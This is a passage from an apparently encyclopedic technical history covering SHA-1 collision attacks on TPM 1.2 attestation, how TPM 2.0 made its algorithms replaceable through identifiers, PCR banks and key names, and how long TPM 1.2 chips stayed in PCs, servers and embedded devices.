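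Hughes (2017) took up the question of feasibility. He thought the attack was hard in general but "trivial with collusion". It would go like this:

1. An insider at a firmware vendor prepares two images with the same SHA-1 hash, one harmless and one malicious.
2. The harmless image passes review, and the vendor ships it.
3. Operators record its hash as a good reference value.
4. Later, the attacker installs the malicious image on selected machines, and attestation reports them as clean.

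In Hughes's view, no amount of review could catch a future collision.

Laurie (2017) was less sure, because with the attacks then available, the two images would be identical except for the colliding blocks. The harmless image would therefore have to contain the malicious code too, inactive, along with code to activate it if certain bits had certain values. The victim could find this in the harmless image. Laurie called the attack "somewhat hard to pull off, but not impossible". He also wondered whether attestation might avoid the problem by using HMAC with a random key. Hughes replied that he understood the measurement to be plain SHA-1 over the firmware, which is correct for TPM 1.2.

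Gutmann was right about key storage, but Hughes had described a feasible attack on attestation. Hughes overstated what the attack could do in 2017, because a careful reviewer could have noticed dormant code that depended on a block of random-looking data. The attacker also has to get the malicious image onto the machine. If the machine checks a SHA-1 signature on its firmware, the harmless image's signature is also valid for the malicious one. If the signature uses SHA-256, the malicious image fails the check, and the attacker needs another way in, such as physical access to the flash chip.

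An insider does not need a collision to put a backdoor in the firmware that everyone receives. With a colliding pair, however, only the chosen targets receive working malicious code, so it is less likely to be discovered.

### Chosen-prefix collisions

Laurie's objection depended on the two images having the same contents outside the colliding blocks. A chosen-prefix collision removes that restriction. The attacker starts with any two beginnings, *P* and *P′*, and computes two short endings, *M* and *M′*, such that

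`H(P ‖ M) = H(P′ ‖ M′)`

A chosen-prefix collision is harder to find than an ordinary collision because the two prefixes leave SHA-1 in unrelated internal states. The attacker tries many variations until the difference between the states is one that known techniques can remove, then removes it gradually with a series of further blocks.

Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first such attack on SHA-1 and published it in 2020. They paid US$75,000 to rent 900 Nvidia GTX 1060 gaming graphics cards for two months. The endings took up part of one block and nine full ones, fewer than 640 bytes in all. As a demonstration, they made two keys for the email encryption system PGP, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's. A third party's signature on the attacker's key was also valid for the key in the victim's name.

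| Published | Result | Hash computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Collision, in theory | 2⁶⁹, later 2⁶³ | Nobody ran it |
| 2017 | First real collision | 2⁶⁴·⁷ | |
| 2020 | Collision by an improved method | 2⁶¹·² | US$11,000 (estimate) |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2⁶³·⁴ | US$75,000 paid, US$45,000 estimated for a repeat |

The figures from 2017 on count computations on a graphics card. Leurent and Peyrin based their estimates on renting a GTX 1060 for US$35 a month. One card would need about 27 years for an ordinary collision and 107 years for a chosen-prefix one, but the work divides easily among many cards. The researchers paid more than they had estimated because rental prices had risen and they lost some time tuning the attack. They expected better hardware to lower the cost further.

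The 2020 result matters more to a firmware insider than the 2017 one because the harmless image no longer has to contain any malicious code. The insider writes two different programs, pads them to the same length, and adds the colliding data after each. Anything that follows must be the same in both images, so it is easiest to put the colliding data near the end. A reviewer of the harmless image would see clean code and a few hundred random-looking bytes, which are common in firmware because keys, signatures and compressed data look the same. The 2020 result brought Hughes's remark about review much closer to the truth, and a small criminal group could afford the attack.

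Collision attacks don't help an outsider, who still needs a second preimage. When Polk reviewed the attacks for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2011, nobody had published a second-preimage attack specific to full SHA-1, and the 2017 and 2020 results are both collisions.

The insider also has to compute the collision before the harmless image is released. Firmware from before 2017 is therefore unlikely to have a malicious version with the same SHA-1 hash, unless an attacker with very large resources had secretly run the attack by then. The danger is greatest for new firmware on machines whose TPMs can measure only with SHA-1.

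## The TPM 2.0 redesign and how it selects algorithms

TCG responded to the SHA-1 attacks with a new specification, TPM 2.0. According to *History of the TPM*, the working group's original mandate was only to make the hash function replaceable, but the group redesigned nearly everything and dropped compatibility with TPM 1.2. It also made every other algorithm replaceable, hoping TPM 2.0 could then be the last major TPM specification.

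### How a longer hash led to a new design

A 32-byte hash made TPM 1.2's stored keys too large for one RSA block, so the group turned to a symmetric cipher, which the original designers had left off the chip.

TPM 2.0 gives each storage key a secret random seed in addition to its RSA or elliptic-curve key pair. To store a new key under it, the TPM does the following:

1. It derives a symmetric key from the seed and the new key's name (a hash of its public description, explained below).
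2. It encrypts the new key's private half with a cipher such as AES, in a mode that accepts input of any length.
3. It derives a second key from the seed and uses it to compute an HMAC over the encrypted data and the name.

When software loads the key again, the TPM checks the HMAC before it decrypts anything. The check stops anyone from attaching a different public description, as pubDataDigest did in TPM 1.2. Checking first also makes it harder to extract the symmetric key by measuring the chip's power consumption, because the chip never decrypts data an attacker has made up.

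The derivation itself uses a hash. For each round *i*, the TPM computes

`K(i) = HMAC(seed, i ‖ label ‖ 0 ‖ context ‖ L)`

where the label is a word such as STORAGE that identifies the purpose, the context here is the name, and *L* is the number of bits needed. The TPM joins the results of as many rounds as it needs and cuts off the excess. Different labels give unrelated keys, so one seed can serve several purposes.

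The TPM now performs its slow public-key operation only when it imports a key. The sender then encrypts a fresh seed with the public half of the storage key and protects the private data with keys derived from that seed.

A longer hash now just makes the stored data a few bytes longer. The change also made elliptic-curve storage keys possible. The old method would have excluded them because they can't encrypt a block of data directly as RSA can.

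Once the size limit was gone and the structures had to change anyway, the group reconsidered the rest of the design:

| | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-1 | Any with an identifier |
| Public-key algorithms | RSA | RSA, elliptic curves and others |
| Protection of stored keys | One RSA encryption | Symmetric encryption and an HMAC |
| Authorisation | Separate schemes for using, delegating and migrating keys | One framework with passwords, HMACs and policies |
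| Key hierarchies | One, controlled by the owner | Separate ones for firmware, owner and endorsement keys, and a temporary one |
| Setup before use | Needed | Not needed |

TPM 1.2 had stayed compatible with version 1.1b, but the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) stated that TPM 2.0 need not be compatible with earlier versions. It did take care that the two command formats could not be confused. Every command starts with a two-byte tag, and TCG never assigns the values used as command tags in TPM 1.2 (00C1 to 00C6 in hexadecimal) to algorithms in TPM 2.0. TCG also changed the error code for a bad tag to match TPM 1.2's, so that an old driver sending commands to a new chip would get a response it could interpret.

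### From draft to international standard

David Grawrock of Intel chaired the group while it settled the main features. The group then decided to change all the structures so that none depended on a particular algorithm. This raised a new problem, which the members discussed at length. If keys can use different algorithms, a user must be able to find out which ones a key uses and which ones protect it in storage in order to judge how secure it is.

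After Grawrock stepped down as chair, Hewlett-Packard took over the role and Microsoft contributed a full-time editor, David Wooten. The group decided that the specification should be compilable, so Wooten wrote a software emulator of the chip along with the text. Anyone unsure what a passage means can compile the code and see how the emulator behaves.

The C code is part of the specification. In the volume on commands, the tables of fields take precedence over the code, and the code takes precedence over the English description. Makers may write their own code as long as the chip behaves the same way from the outside. The published code doesn't include the basic cryptographic algorithms, so every maker has to supply those from an external library or in hardware.

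The Trusted Computing Group lists revision 00.96, from March 2013, as the earliest published version of the library specification. Revision 00.99 followed in October 2013 and revision 01.16 in October 2014. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* (2015) made TPM 2.0 an international standard in December 2015, as the second edition of the standard that had covered TPM 1.2. The first published revision came about eight years after work began in 2005, a little longer than Bellovin's minimum estimate for changing an algorithm in internet protocols.

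### National algorithms

Governments had their own reasons to want replaceable algorithms. China regulates commercial cryptography and promotes its own algorithms, and it had developed the Trusted Cryptography Module, a counterpart to the TPM that used them. A TPM limited to RSA and SHA-1 was unlikely to succeed there.

TPM 2.0 can use three Chinese algorithms: the elliptic-curve scheme SM2, the hash SM3 and the block cipher SM4. The 2019 edition of the architecture volume cites the 2012 Chinese standards for them and lists three contributors from the Chinese chip maker Nationz. TCG has also assigned ID numbers to Camellia, a Japanese cipher, and to the Brainpool elliptic curves, which came from a German-led group.

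One fixed replacement for SHA-1 could not have met all these demands. But because the algorithms are selectable, two chips can both comply with the library specification and have no hash in common.

### Identifiers and the registry

TPM 2.0 identifies every algorithm by a 16-bit number. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) lists the numbers, with values up to 7FFF for algorithms and the upper half of the range for other structure tags. A selection:

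| Identifier (hexadecimal) | Algorithm | Digest in bytes | Class in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | RSA | | Standard |
| 0004 | SHA-1 | 20 | Standard |
| 0006 | AES | | Standard |
| 000B | SHA-256 | 32 | Standard |
| 000C | SHA-384 | 48 | Standard |
| 000D | SHA-512 | 64 | Assigned |
| 0012 | SM3 | 32 | Assigned |
| 0018 | ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature | | Standard |
| 0023 | Elliptic-curve keys | | Standard |
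| 0070 | LMS, a hash-based signature | | Assigned |

TCG classes an algorithm as "Standard" if at least one TCG specification requires it, and as "Assigned" if it has a number but no TCG specification requires it. TCG intends to move ageing algorithms into a third class, "Legacy", but in August 2023 SHA-1 was still "Standard".

TCG adds algorithms to the registry according to its members' needs and does no cryptanalysis, so inclusion is not an endorsement. But a TPM may implement only algorithms that have a number in the registry, so a maker or government that wants a new one needs TCG to add it.

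The numbers were originally part of the library specification. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) later moved them into the registry, which it can update separately, and published version 2.0 of the registry in July 2025. A number alone doesn't make an algorithm usable. LMS received its number in March 2023, but the TPM lacked the commands and structures for post-quantum signatures until version 185 of the library in 2026.

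For a hash, the algorithm identifier also determines the length of the digest. Wherever the algorithm has to be stated, a structure called TPMT_HA replaces TPM 1.2's fixed TPM_DIGEST. The *TPMT_HA Struct Reference* for coreboot, an open-source PC firmware, shows its two fields, hashAlg (the identifier) and digest. A program that receives this structure reads the two-byte identifier, looks up the corresponding digest length, and reads that many more bytes. After 00 04 it reads 20 bytes, and after 00 0B it reads 32.

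This format is compact, but a program that doesn't recognise an identifier can't find where the digest ends, so it can't skip to the next digest in a list. The newer boot event log format avoids this problem by starting with a table of the algorithms in use and their digest lengths.

Elsewhere TPM 2.0 uses a sized buffer, which has a two-byte length followed by the data. The buffer can hold a digest of any length but doesn't identify the algorithm, which the reader has to get from another field in the same structure.

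For most other algorithms, the identifier specifies only a family, and further fields give the details. TPM 1.2 had a separate identifier for each of three AES key sizes. TPM 2.0 has one identifier for AES and a field for the key size, so a longer key doesn't need a new identifier.

### One measurement in two PCR banks

A TPM 2.0 can keep several sets of PCRs, called banks, each with its own hash algorithm. A chip with a SHA-1 bank and a SHA-256 bank has two versions of PCR 4, one 20 bytes long and one 32. Older software can still use the SHA-1 bank while newer software uses the SHA-256 bank.

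Suppose that a PC's firmware is about to start a boot loader, which it measures into PCR 4. It hashes the file twice, once with each algorithm, and sends both digests to the TPM in a single extend command:

| Field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Header: tag, total length, command code | 10 | Total length 87 |
| PCR number | 4 | 4 |
| Length of the authorisation | 4 | 9 |
| Authorisation | 9 | An empty password |
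| Number of digests | 4 | 2 |
| First identifier | 2 | 00 04 (SHA-1) |
| First digest | 20 | SHA-1 of the loader |
| Second identifier | 2 | 00 0B (SHA-256) |
| Second digest | 32 | SHA-256 of the loader |
| **Total** | **87** | |

The TPM matches each digest to the bank with the same identifier and makes two separate calculations:

`PCR4 (SHA-1 bank) = SHA-1(old value, 20 bytes ‖ digest, 20 bytes)`

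`PCR4 (SHA-256 bank) = SHA-256(old value, 32 bytes ‖ digest, 32 bytes)`

The first calculation is the same as in TPM 1.2, so a SHA-1 bank gives the same value an older chip would have given for the same measurements. Neither calculation's result can be computed from the other's.

Suppose an insider has prepared a second loader with the same SHA-1 hash, as in the attack that Hughes described. The SHA-1 register has the same value whichever loader runs, but the SHA-256 register's value differs. A verifier can therefore detect the substitution if it checks the SHA-256 bank, but not if it still checks only the SHA-1 bank.

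Firmware can also send the data itself to the TPM, which hashes it with every algorithm it supports, extends the banks, and returns the digests for the event log. One command can take up to 1,024 bytes, and a series of commands can take more. With this method, the firmware doesn't need a list of the TPM's algorithms, but sending a whole boot loader over a slow connection takes time.

If the firmware sends no digest for a bank, the TPM leaves that bank unchanged and reports no error. (On some real machines this left whole banks unused, with serious consequences.)

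The Trusted Computing Group requires a chip to have a bank for every hash algorithm it supports, but a bank may contain no registers, to save memory. A full bank of 24 registers takes 480 bytes with SHA-1, 768 with SHA-256, 1,152 with SHA-384 and 1,536 with SHA-512. On chips that allow it, the platform firmware can use the TPM2_PCR_Allocate command to choose which registers exist in which bank. The new allocation takes effect when the TPM next restarts and lasts until the firmware changes it again. Makers may also ship chips with a fixed allocation.

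### Quotes under more than one hash

To request a quote, a program sends a list in which each entry has a hash identifier and a string with one bit for each PCR. To select PCRs 0, 4 and 7 in the SHA-256 bank, it sends the identifier 00 0B and sets bits 0, 4 and 7, which makes the first byte of the string 91 in hexadecimal. A single quote can cover registers from several banks.

TPM 2.0 also separates the hash choices within a quote, all of which were SHA-1 in TPM 1.2. The selection list determines the PCR bank, while the signing key determines the hash for the combined PCR values and for the signature. An attestation key's signature scheme and hash must be set when the key is created, so a verifier can't request different ones for a particular quote.

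Because of this separation, a TPM can sign a quote of the SHA-1 bank with a SHA-256 signature. An attacker couldn't use a SHA-1 collision to forge the signature, but two boot loaders with the same SHA-1 hash would still produce the same quote. A verifier therefore has to check the identifiers in the selection list as well as the signature algorithm.

Multiple banks also made quotes less convenient. The reply to a TPM 1.2 quote command could include the PCR values, but with several banks of longer hashes, the values might not fit into the chip's response buffer. A TPM 2.0 returns only their combined hash, and software has to read the values separately. A register may change between the two commands, so the software may have to read the values before and after the quote, or repeat the quote until they match.

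### Key templates and names

A program that wants a new key sends the TPM a template, which has the same layout as the key's eventual public description. An attestation key that uses ECDSA with the common P-256 curve could have this one:

| Field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Type of key | 2 | 00 23 (elliptic curve) |
| Name algorithm | 2 | 00 0B (SHA-256) |
| Attributes | 4 | Restricted, signing, and so on |
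| Policy | 2 | Empty (length zero) |
| Symmetric algorithm | 2 | 00 10 (none) |
| Signature scheme | 2 | 00 18 (ECDSA) |
| Hash for signatures | 2 | 00 0B (SHA-256) |
| Curve | 2 | 00 03 (P-256) |
| Key derivation scheme | 2 | 00 10 (none) |
| Public key | 68 | Two 32-byte coordinates, each with a two-byte length |
| **Total** | **88** | |

The TPM checks that it supports everything in the template, generates the key and fills in the public key. To use SHA-384 and the larger curve P-384, the program changes two hash identifiers and the curve number. The public description grows to 120 bytes, but its layout stays the same. Changing the type to RSA replaces the curve fields with fields for the key's length and exponent.

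The TPM then gives the key a name:

`Name = name algorithm ‖ H(public description)`

Here H is the hash that the name algorithm specifies. A name takes 22 bytes with SHA-1, 34 with SHA-256 and 50 with SHA-384. The identifier in front is necessary because the digest alone would not show which hash to check it with. For example, SHA-256 and SM3 both produce 32 bytes.

The name also protects the choice of algorithms. Every identifier in the template is part of the public description, so changing one changes the name. If an attacker edits a stored key's description to specify a weaker signature scheme, the HMAC over the name no longer matches and the TPM won't load the key. The name is also included in the challenge that a certificate authority uses to certify an attestation key, and in the calculation that authorises commands.

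A key is only as secure as the keys above it in storage, however. The TPM therefore also computes a qualified name, which combines a key's name with the qualified name of its parent:

`Qualified name = name algorithm ‖ H(parent's qualified name ‖ Name)`

Someone who knows the public descriptions of all the keys in the chain can recompute the qualified name and confirm which algorithms protect the key. This solves the problem the working group had discussed, although it takes the user some work. The qualified name itself does not indicate whether an algorithm is weak.

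### Policies

The owner of a key or a sealed secret can attach a policy, a set of conditions that software must meet before using it. TPM 2.0 represents a policy of any length by a single digest, built up in the same way as a PCR. It starts at zero, and each condition that the software satisfies extends it. For a condition on PCR values, the calculation is

`P_new = H(P_old ‖ command code ‖ PCR selection ‖ hash of the PCR values)`

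The TPM allows the operation if the final digest equals the one in the object's public description. It applies the conditions in the order they arrive, and operators such as OR come after the conditions they combine. According to *History of the TPM*, this order made the specification easier to implement but harder to understand.

The policy digest uses the object's name algorithm, while the PCR selection specifies the bank, which has its own hash algorithm. A disk key may therefore have a SHA-256 policy that depends on SHA-1 registers.

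Turning on a SHA-256 bank does not change a disk key already sealed to the SHA-1 bank. The policy digest covers the reference to the SHA-1 bank, and the sealed object's name covers the policy digest, so the owner normally has to seal the key again under a new policy. The owner can avoid this by sealing the key from the start under a policy that accepts any later policy signed with a chosen key. Changing the name algorithm still requires a new object.

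### Endorsement keys from a stored seed

A TPM 1.2 needed only one endorsement key, an RSA key. Because the algorithms in TPM 2.0 are replaceable, a TPM may need one endorsement key for RSA and others for various elliptic curves, and storing them all would take too much permanent memory.

The chip therefore stores a random value, the endorsement primary seed, and derives endorsement keys from it when needed. The derivation is deterministic, so the same seed and template always give the same key:

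1. At the factory, the maker creates a seed in the chip, or generates one outside and injects it.
2. The maker derives key pairs for the templates that customers are likely to want, and signs certificates for the public halves.
3. The chip can ship with the seed and without any of the key pairs.
4. The owner supplies one of the same templates, and the TPM derives the key that matches the certificate.
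5. The owner can store the key in the chip's permanent memory or derive it again each time.

Finding the two primes for an RSA key takes an unpredictable amount of time. A manufacturer that injects seeds can calculate the keys in advance and discard any seeds that would make the search slow.

Two more stored seeds work the same way, one for the platform firmware's keys and one for the owner's storage keys. Each seed has its own lifetime. Clearing the TPM for a new owner replaces the storage seed but keeps the endorsement seed, so the maker's certificates remain valid. A fourth seed, used for temporary keys, changes at every reset.

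A seed must have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of the strongest algorithm on the chip. RSA with 2,048-bit keys has an estimated strength of 112 bits, so a chip with nothing stronger needs a 224-bit seed. If the chip also has AES with 256-bit keys, the seed must have 512 bits.

This rule complicates firmware updates that add stronger algorithms, since the chip may then need a longer seed. TCG requires an updated chip to still produce the endorsement keys that have factory certificates, at least until someone deliberately changes the seed. An updated chip can derive an endorsement key for a new algorithm, but the maker may not have certified that key. As one solution, the specification suggests that the maker set up a secret value that only a chip with trusted firmware can use. The maker can then rely on this secret to check the new key remotely and certify it.

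### Who chooses the algorithm

A TPM reports which algorithms it supports, and the caller picks from them. This differs from the negotiation in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, where the browser sends a list of algorithms it supports and the server picks from that list.

The caller starts with the command TPM2_GetCapability, which can return a list of the chip's algorithms. iPXE includes the structure for this list, TPML_ALG_PROPERTY, in its TPM 2.0 definitions. Another query returns the banks and the registers in each. The algorithm list has an entry for RSA but doesn't show which key lengths the chip supports, so the caller can test a particular combination with a separate command, TPM2_TestParms.

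The caller then puts its chosen algorithm identifiers into a template, an extend command or a quote request. The TPM either carries out the command or returns an error, never an alternative. It doesn't rank algorithms by strength, so if the chip supports both SHA-1 and SHA-256, a request for either is equally valid.

Several parties make these choices at different times. The firmware selects which banks to fill, the operating system or an application selects the templates for its keys, and the verifier selects which banks and signatures to accept. Attestation moves away from SHA-1 only when all of them have changed. A compromised machine could also falsely report to a verifier that its TPM has only a SHA-1 bank. The chip can't prevent this downgrade, so the verifier needs its own rule for rejecting SHA-1.

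The profile for each type of platform specifies which algorithms a TPM must support, since the library specification doesn't require any particular set. TCG expects each profile to require at least one hash, one symmetric cipher and one public-key algorithm, because a TPM can't do all its jobs without them. Manufacturers may add others.

A program written for PCs can therefore assume that the chip supports the algorithms in the PC Client profile, but it has to query the chip for any others. Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* describes version 1.07 of the profile as the baseline for post-quantum TPMs. The library contains both mandatory and optional commands and parameters, and the profile separates them.

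Profiles also affect how long TPMs support an old algorithm. Although TPM 2.0 made it easy to add algorithms, in the 2019 library TCG still expected makers to keep supporting RSA-2048 and SHA-1 for compatibility with TPM 1.2, unless that support would prevent a TPM from being sold.

### What stays fixed in a given chip

The algorithm identifiers make the specification flexible, but a TPM can use only the algorithms its maker built into its hardware or firmware. If a template or stored key identifies an algorithm the chip doesn't support, the TPM returns an error.

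Buffer size is a second limit. The format allows a sized buffer to be up to 65,535 bytes long, but both the chip and the software that communicates with it set aside much less. A header file of TPM definitions in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, allows at most 512 bytes for an RSA key, enough for 4,096 bits. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, so a buffer designed around RSA can't hold it, whatever algorithm identifier precedes it.

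The chip's working memory is also limited. At a minimum, the specification requires room for two loaded keys or similar objects, three authorisation sessions, all the PCRs, and the largest command or response. TCG notes that this maximum size depends on the algorithms the chip supports. Larger keys and signatures therefore increase several of these requirements, and a firmware update cannot add memory to a discrete chip.

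A firmware update can add algorithms if the hardware has enough memory and speed, but TCG made update support optional. TCG describes a method in which the first command carries a signed digest of the first block of new firmware. The TPM checks the signature, then checks each block against its expected digest. Manufacturers may use their own methods if those are at least as robust.

The chip's maker, not the caller, chooses the algorithm that the chip uses to verify firmware signatures. The maker also installs the public key, usually at the factory. If it is an RSA key, an attacker with a large quantum computer could compute the private key and sign malicious firmware, even if the owner had stopped using RSA for everything else. The maker can replace the key with an update only if the chip stores it in rewritable memory, and the update must reach the chip before attackers can forge one of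 their own.

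## How long TPM 1.2 chips stayed in service

PC makers kept buying TPM 1.2 chips after the TPM 2.0 specification came out, and machines that already had the older chips were unaffected. Microsoft had the most influence over the move to TPM 2.0 on PCs. It certifies new models for Windows, so it could require TPM 2.0 in them. It also decides how long each version of Windows gets security updates, which affects how long people keep old PCs.

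### Two attempts to require TPM 2.0 in new PCs

Windows 8 supported TPM 2.0 from its release in October 2012, according to Dell's *TPM 1.2 vs 2.0 Key Differences and Features*. TCG published the first revision of the specification five months later. The first PCs required to have TPM 2.0 were connected-standby systems, meaning tablets and thin laptops that stay online while asleep.

In 2013 Osborn and Challener reported Microsoft's announcement that every system submitted for Windows certification after 1 January 2015 would need a TPM 2.0. Microsoft then dropped this requirement for Windows 8 and 8.1, except on connected-standby systems, in an update to the September 2013 edition of its *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems*. The stated aim was to give PC makers more freedom in designing their 2014 products. A maker that chose to include a TPM 2.0 still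 had to meet the technical requirements for one, including those on endorsement certificates.

The second attempt succeeded. CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016) reported that in April 2016 Microsoft gave makers of PCs, tablets and phones until 28 July to include TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 devices. They also had to ship it switched on. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*, the rule covered every desktop edition, from Home to Enterprise, but not Windows 10 IoT Core, the edition for small boards such as the Raspberry Pi. Microsoft accepted either a discrete or a firmware TPM, so a PC maker could comply without buying a separate chip.

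Directions on Microsoft (2016), from a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, pointed out that many Windows features also worked with an older TPM. Owners of existing PCs therefore had little reason to hurry to upgrade.

The rule applied only to devices sold with Windows 10, and many companies still used Windows 7. Dell lists Windows 7 as unable to use a TPM 2.0 except in one 64-bit configuration on some models, and HP supported only TPM 1.2 on its Windows 7 machines. This is probably why some new PCs still had TPM 1.2 long after July 2016. Dell's list of computers that may have shipped with TPM 1.2 firmware includes models made as late as 2018.

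### Windows 11 and the end of Windows 10

Windows 11, released in 2021, was the first version to require TPM 2.0 for upgrading an existing PC. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023) explains that a PC upgrades automatically only if its processor, memory and TPM all meet the requirements. Microsoft let people install Windows 11 manually on PCs with unsupported processors, but did not guarantee future updates.

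A PC with a TPM 1.2 could stay on Windows 10 instead, which Microsoft kept updating for four more years, until general support ended on 14 October 2025. After that, owners could still get security fixes, but no new features, through the Extended Security Updates programme.

| Windows 10 users | End of security updates |
|---|---|
| Anyone not in an extended programme | October 2025 |
| Consumers who enrol | October 2027, originally October 2026 |
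| Organisations that pay | October 2028 |
| Users of the long-term 2016 editions who pay | 2029 |

The consumer end date for Windows 10 security updates is the most recent to change. Bowden (2026) reported in *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse* that Microsoft quietly added a free second year in June 2026. A memory shortage was raising the price of new PCs at the time, according to James (2026) in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* gives the new end date as 12 October 2027.

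Organisations pay more each year for Windows 10 Extended Security Updates (ESU). eWeek's *Windows 10 ESU Cheat Sheet* puts the price per device at $61 for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third, or $427 in total. An organisation that joins late must also pay for the earlier years, and Microsoft allows no more than three years of ESU.

The long-term editions are for equipment whose owners want few changes, such as machines in factories and hospitals. Support for the 2016 releases ended in 2026, and Windows Central's *Microsoft preps the Extended Security Updates program for Windows 10 LTSB releases* describes up to three more years of paid updates. For the version built into devices, customers have to buy the updates from the manufacturer, which sets the price.

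All these programmes cover Windows 10 regardless of the machine's TPM. A PC with a TPM 1.2 can therefore still be fully patched in late 2026, although its boot measurements use only SHA-1.

### How many PCs still had the old chip

The best public figures come from Lansweeper, a Belgian company whose software inventories organisations' computers. It checked its customers' machines against the Windows 11 requirements shortly before the 2021 release and again in 2022 and 2023. The first survey covered about 30 million Windows devices in 60,000 organisations, according to CRN's *Windows 11 Requirements Too High For Most Workstations*, and the 2023 survey covered about 33 million devices.

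| Share of workstations | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM meets the requirement | About half | About 65% | 74.8% |
| TPM fails | Over 19% | Over 15% | Just under 9% |
| No compatible TPM, or TPM switched off | 28% | About 20% | 16.4% |
| Processor meets the requirement | 44.4% | 57.3% | 67.6% |

The 2021 TPM figures are from TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses*, the 2022 figures are from htxt.co.za, a South African technology site, and the 2023 figures are from Dochy. The 20% for 2022 is 100% minus the other two shares.

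The second row is the closest to a count of TPM 1.2 chips, because it covers machines in which Lansweeper found a TPM that did not qualify. By that measure, roughly one business workstation in five had a TPM 1.2 in 2021, and one in eleven in 2023. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since some of the switched-off TPMs in the third row must also have been old. Adding the whole third row would overcount them, because it also includes PCs with no TPM and PCs with a TPM 2.0 that the owner had never switched on.

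The share that failed fell by about half in two years. If it kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 4% when Windows 10 support ended and would be about 3% in late 2026. These figures are only an extrapolation from three surveys, and they leave out home PCs, whose owners don't follow a company replacement schedule.

In every survey, more workstations failed Windows 11's processor requirement than its TPM requirement. In 2023, at least 7% had an acceptable TPM but an unacceptable processor, so the TPM requirement doesn't account for all the PCs that Windows 11 excluded.

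A month before Windows 10 support ended, Dochy (2025) reported in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* that 39.9% of business devices were not yet running Windows 11, based on data from more than 8 million Windows devices. This figure counts operating systems, not TPM chips, and includes many PCs that could have run Windows 11 but had not upgraded. In 2023, about two-thirds of workstations were eligible for Windows 11, but only 8.35% had moved to it.

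### Servers and equipment outside the Windows rules

Servers did far worse in the same surveys. Only 1.49% passed the TPM test in 2021, and only 2.35% of physical servers passed in 2022, according to BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test*. A large share of the rest probably had no TPM at all, rather than a TPM 1.2, because the module is optional on many servers.

An even smaller share of virtual workstations, 0.23%, had TPM 2.0 enabled in 2021. But an administrator can add a virtual TPM without changing the hardware, so the figure doesn't show how many old chips were in use.

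Server makers also kept the old version available as a setting. According to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's guide *Configuring Trusted Platform Module options*, a newly installed module starts as TPM 2.0, but the administrator can switch it to 1.2. If the server boots in legacy mode, only TPM 1.2 works. A server's age therefore doesn't reliably indicate its TPM version, since an operator with software from the BIOS era could have a recent server whose TPM used only SHA-1.

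Microsoft's certification rule did not apply to Chromebooks, which run Google's operating system. *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9660 TPM1.2* (2018), a data sheet from the German chip maker Infineon, still advertises a TPM 1.2 chip as approved for Chromebooks two years after TPM 2.0 became compulsory for new Windows 10 PCs. The approval doesn't show how many Chromebooks used the chip.

Some Linux users still depend on TPM 1.2. Cooper (2026), in *x86*, cited them as a reason to support the chip in a new secure-boot feature of the Linux kernel.

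### TPM 1.2 chips still on sale

Makers' early end-of-life notices replaced one TPM 1.2 chip with another, so they don't mark the end of TPM 1.2. Atmel's *EOL NO. CE121903* (2012) withdrew a chip built to revision 85 of the 1.2 specification because few customers wanted it. Atmel took last orders in January 2013 and offered a smaller chip, built to revision 116, that could generate keys up to four times as fast. Atmel's *EOL NO. CE132401* then withdrew a version of that newer chip, with last orders in October 2013 and last shipments in April 2014. Its replacement had minor hardware improvements, more permanent memory and updated firmware, but was still a TPM 1.2, although TCG had published TPM 2.0 by then.

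Infineon was still maintaining both its TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0 chips in 2017. Its *INFORMATION NOTE N° 133/17* (2017) announces new firmware for both, and new order numbers for customers who wanted to buy the chips with that firmware installed.

Microchip bought Atmel in 2016 and was still offering Atmel's TPM 1.2 family in June 2026, according to its *Complete Security for PCs and Embedded Systems*. The chips are available with three kinds of electrical connection and in industrial-temperature versions, and Microchip markets them for embedded computers as well as PCs.

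A factory was still making TPM 1.2 chips 20 years after the attack on SHA-1. In March 2026 the distributor Future Electronics had 1,000 of them at $3.47 each, with a factory lead time of eight weeks for more. Future Electronics' *AT97SC3204-X2A1A-10* lists the part as active and gives its date code as 2520, which in the usual format means the twentieth week of 2025.

The listing also describes the chip's endorsement key as "unsigned", which presumably means the maker has not certified it. A buyer who wants to use attestation would then have to certify the key during production.

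Such chips mostly suit manufacturers with an existing design. Replacing a TPM 1.2 with a TPM 2.0 requires new driver software, because the commands are incompatible, and in regulated industries it can require having the whole product approved again. A manufacturer that uses the chip only to store keys gains little from the switch, since SHA-1 collisions don't threaten stored keys. Lansweeper's surveys and Microsoft's support dates don't cover most equipment of this kind, which may well contain the last TPM 1.2 chips in service.

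### Converting a chip from 1.2 to 2.0

Some TPM 1.2 chips could become TPM 2.0 chips through a firmware update. Infineon's *SLB 9660TT1.2* lists an upgrade to TPM 2.0 among the chip's features, and Infineon's *SLB 9665TT2.0* lists a change from TPM 2.0 to TPM 1.2. The two chips have the same pin layout, so a PC maker could use either on the same motherboard.

PC makers distributed the updates for the models they had tested. Dell lists about 90 models from 2015 to 2018, including Latitude laptops, OptiPlex desktops, Precision workstations, rugged tablets and a few industrial gateways. HP offered a tool for its 2015 to 2017 business PCs whose TPM was a third Infineon model, the SLB 9670.

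Converting a machine took more work than an ordinary update. On a Dell PC, Dell tells the owner to go through these steps:

1. Suspend disk encryption, such as Microsoft's BitLocker.
2. Turn off the Windows function that sets up the TPM automatically, so that Windows doesn't take ownership of it again after the restart.
3. Restart the PC, open the firmware's setup menu and clear the TPM.
4. Start Windows again and run the firmware update.

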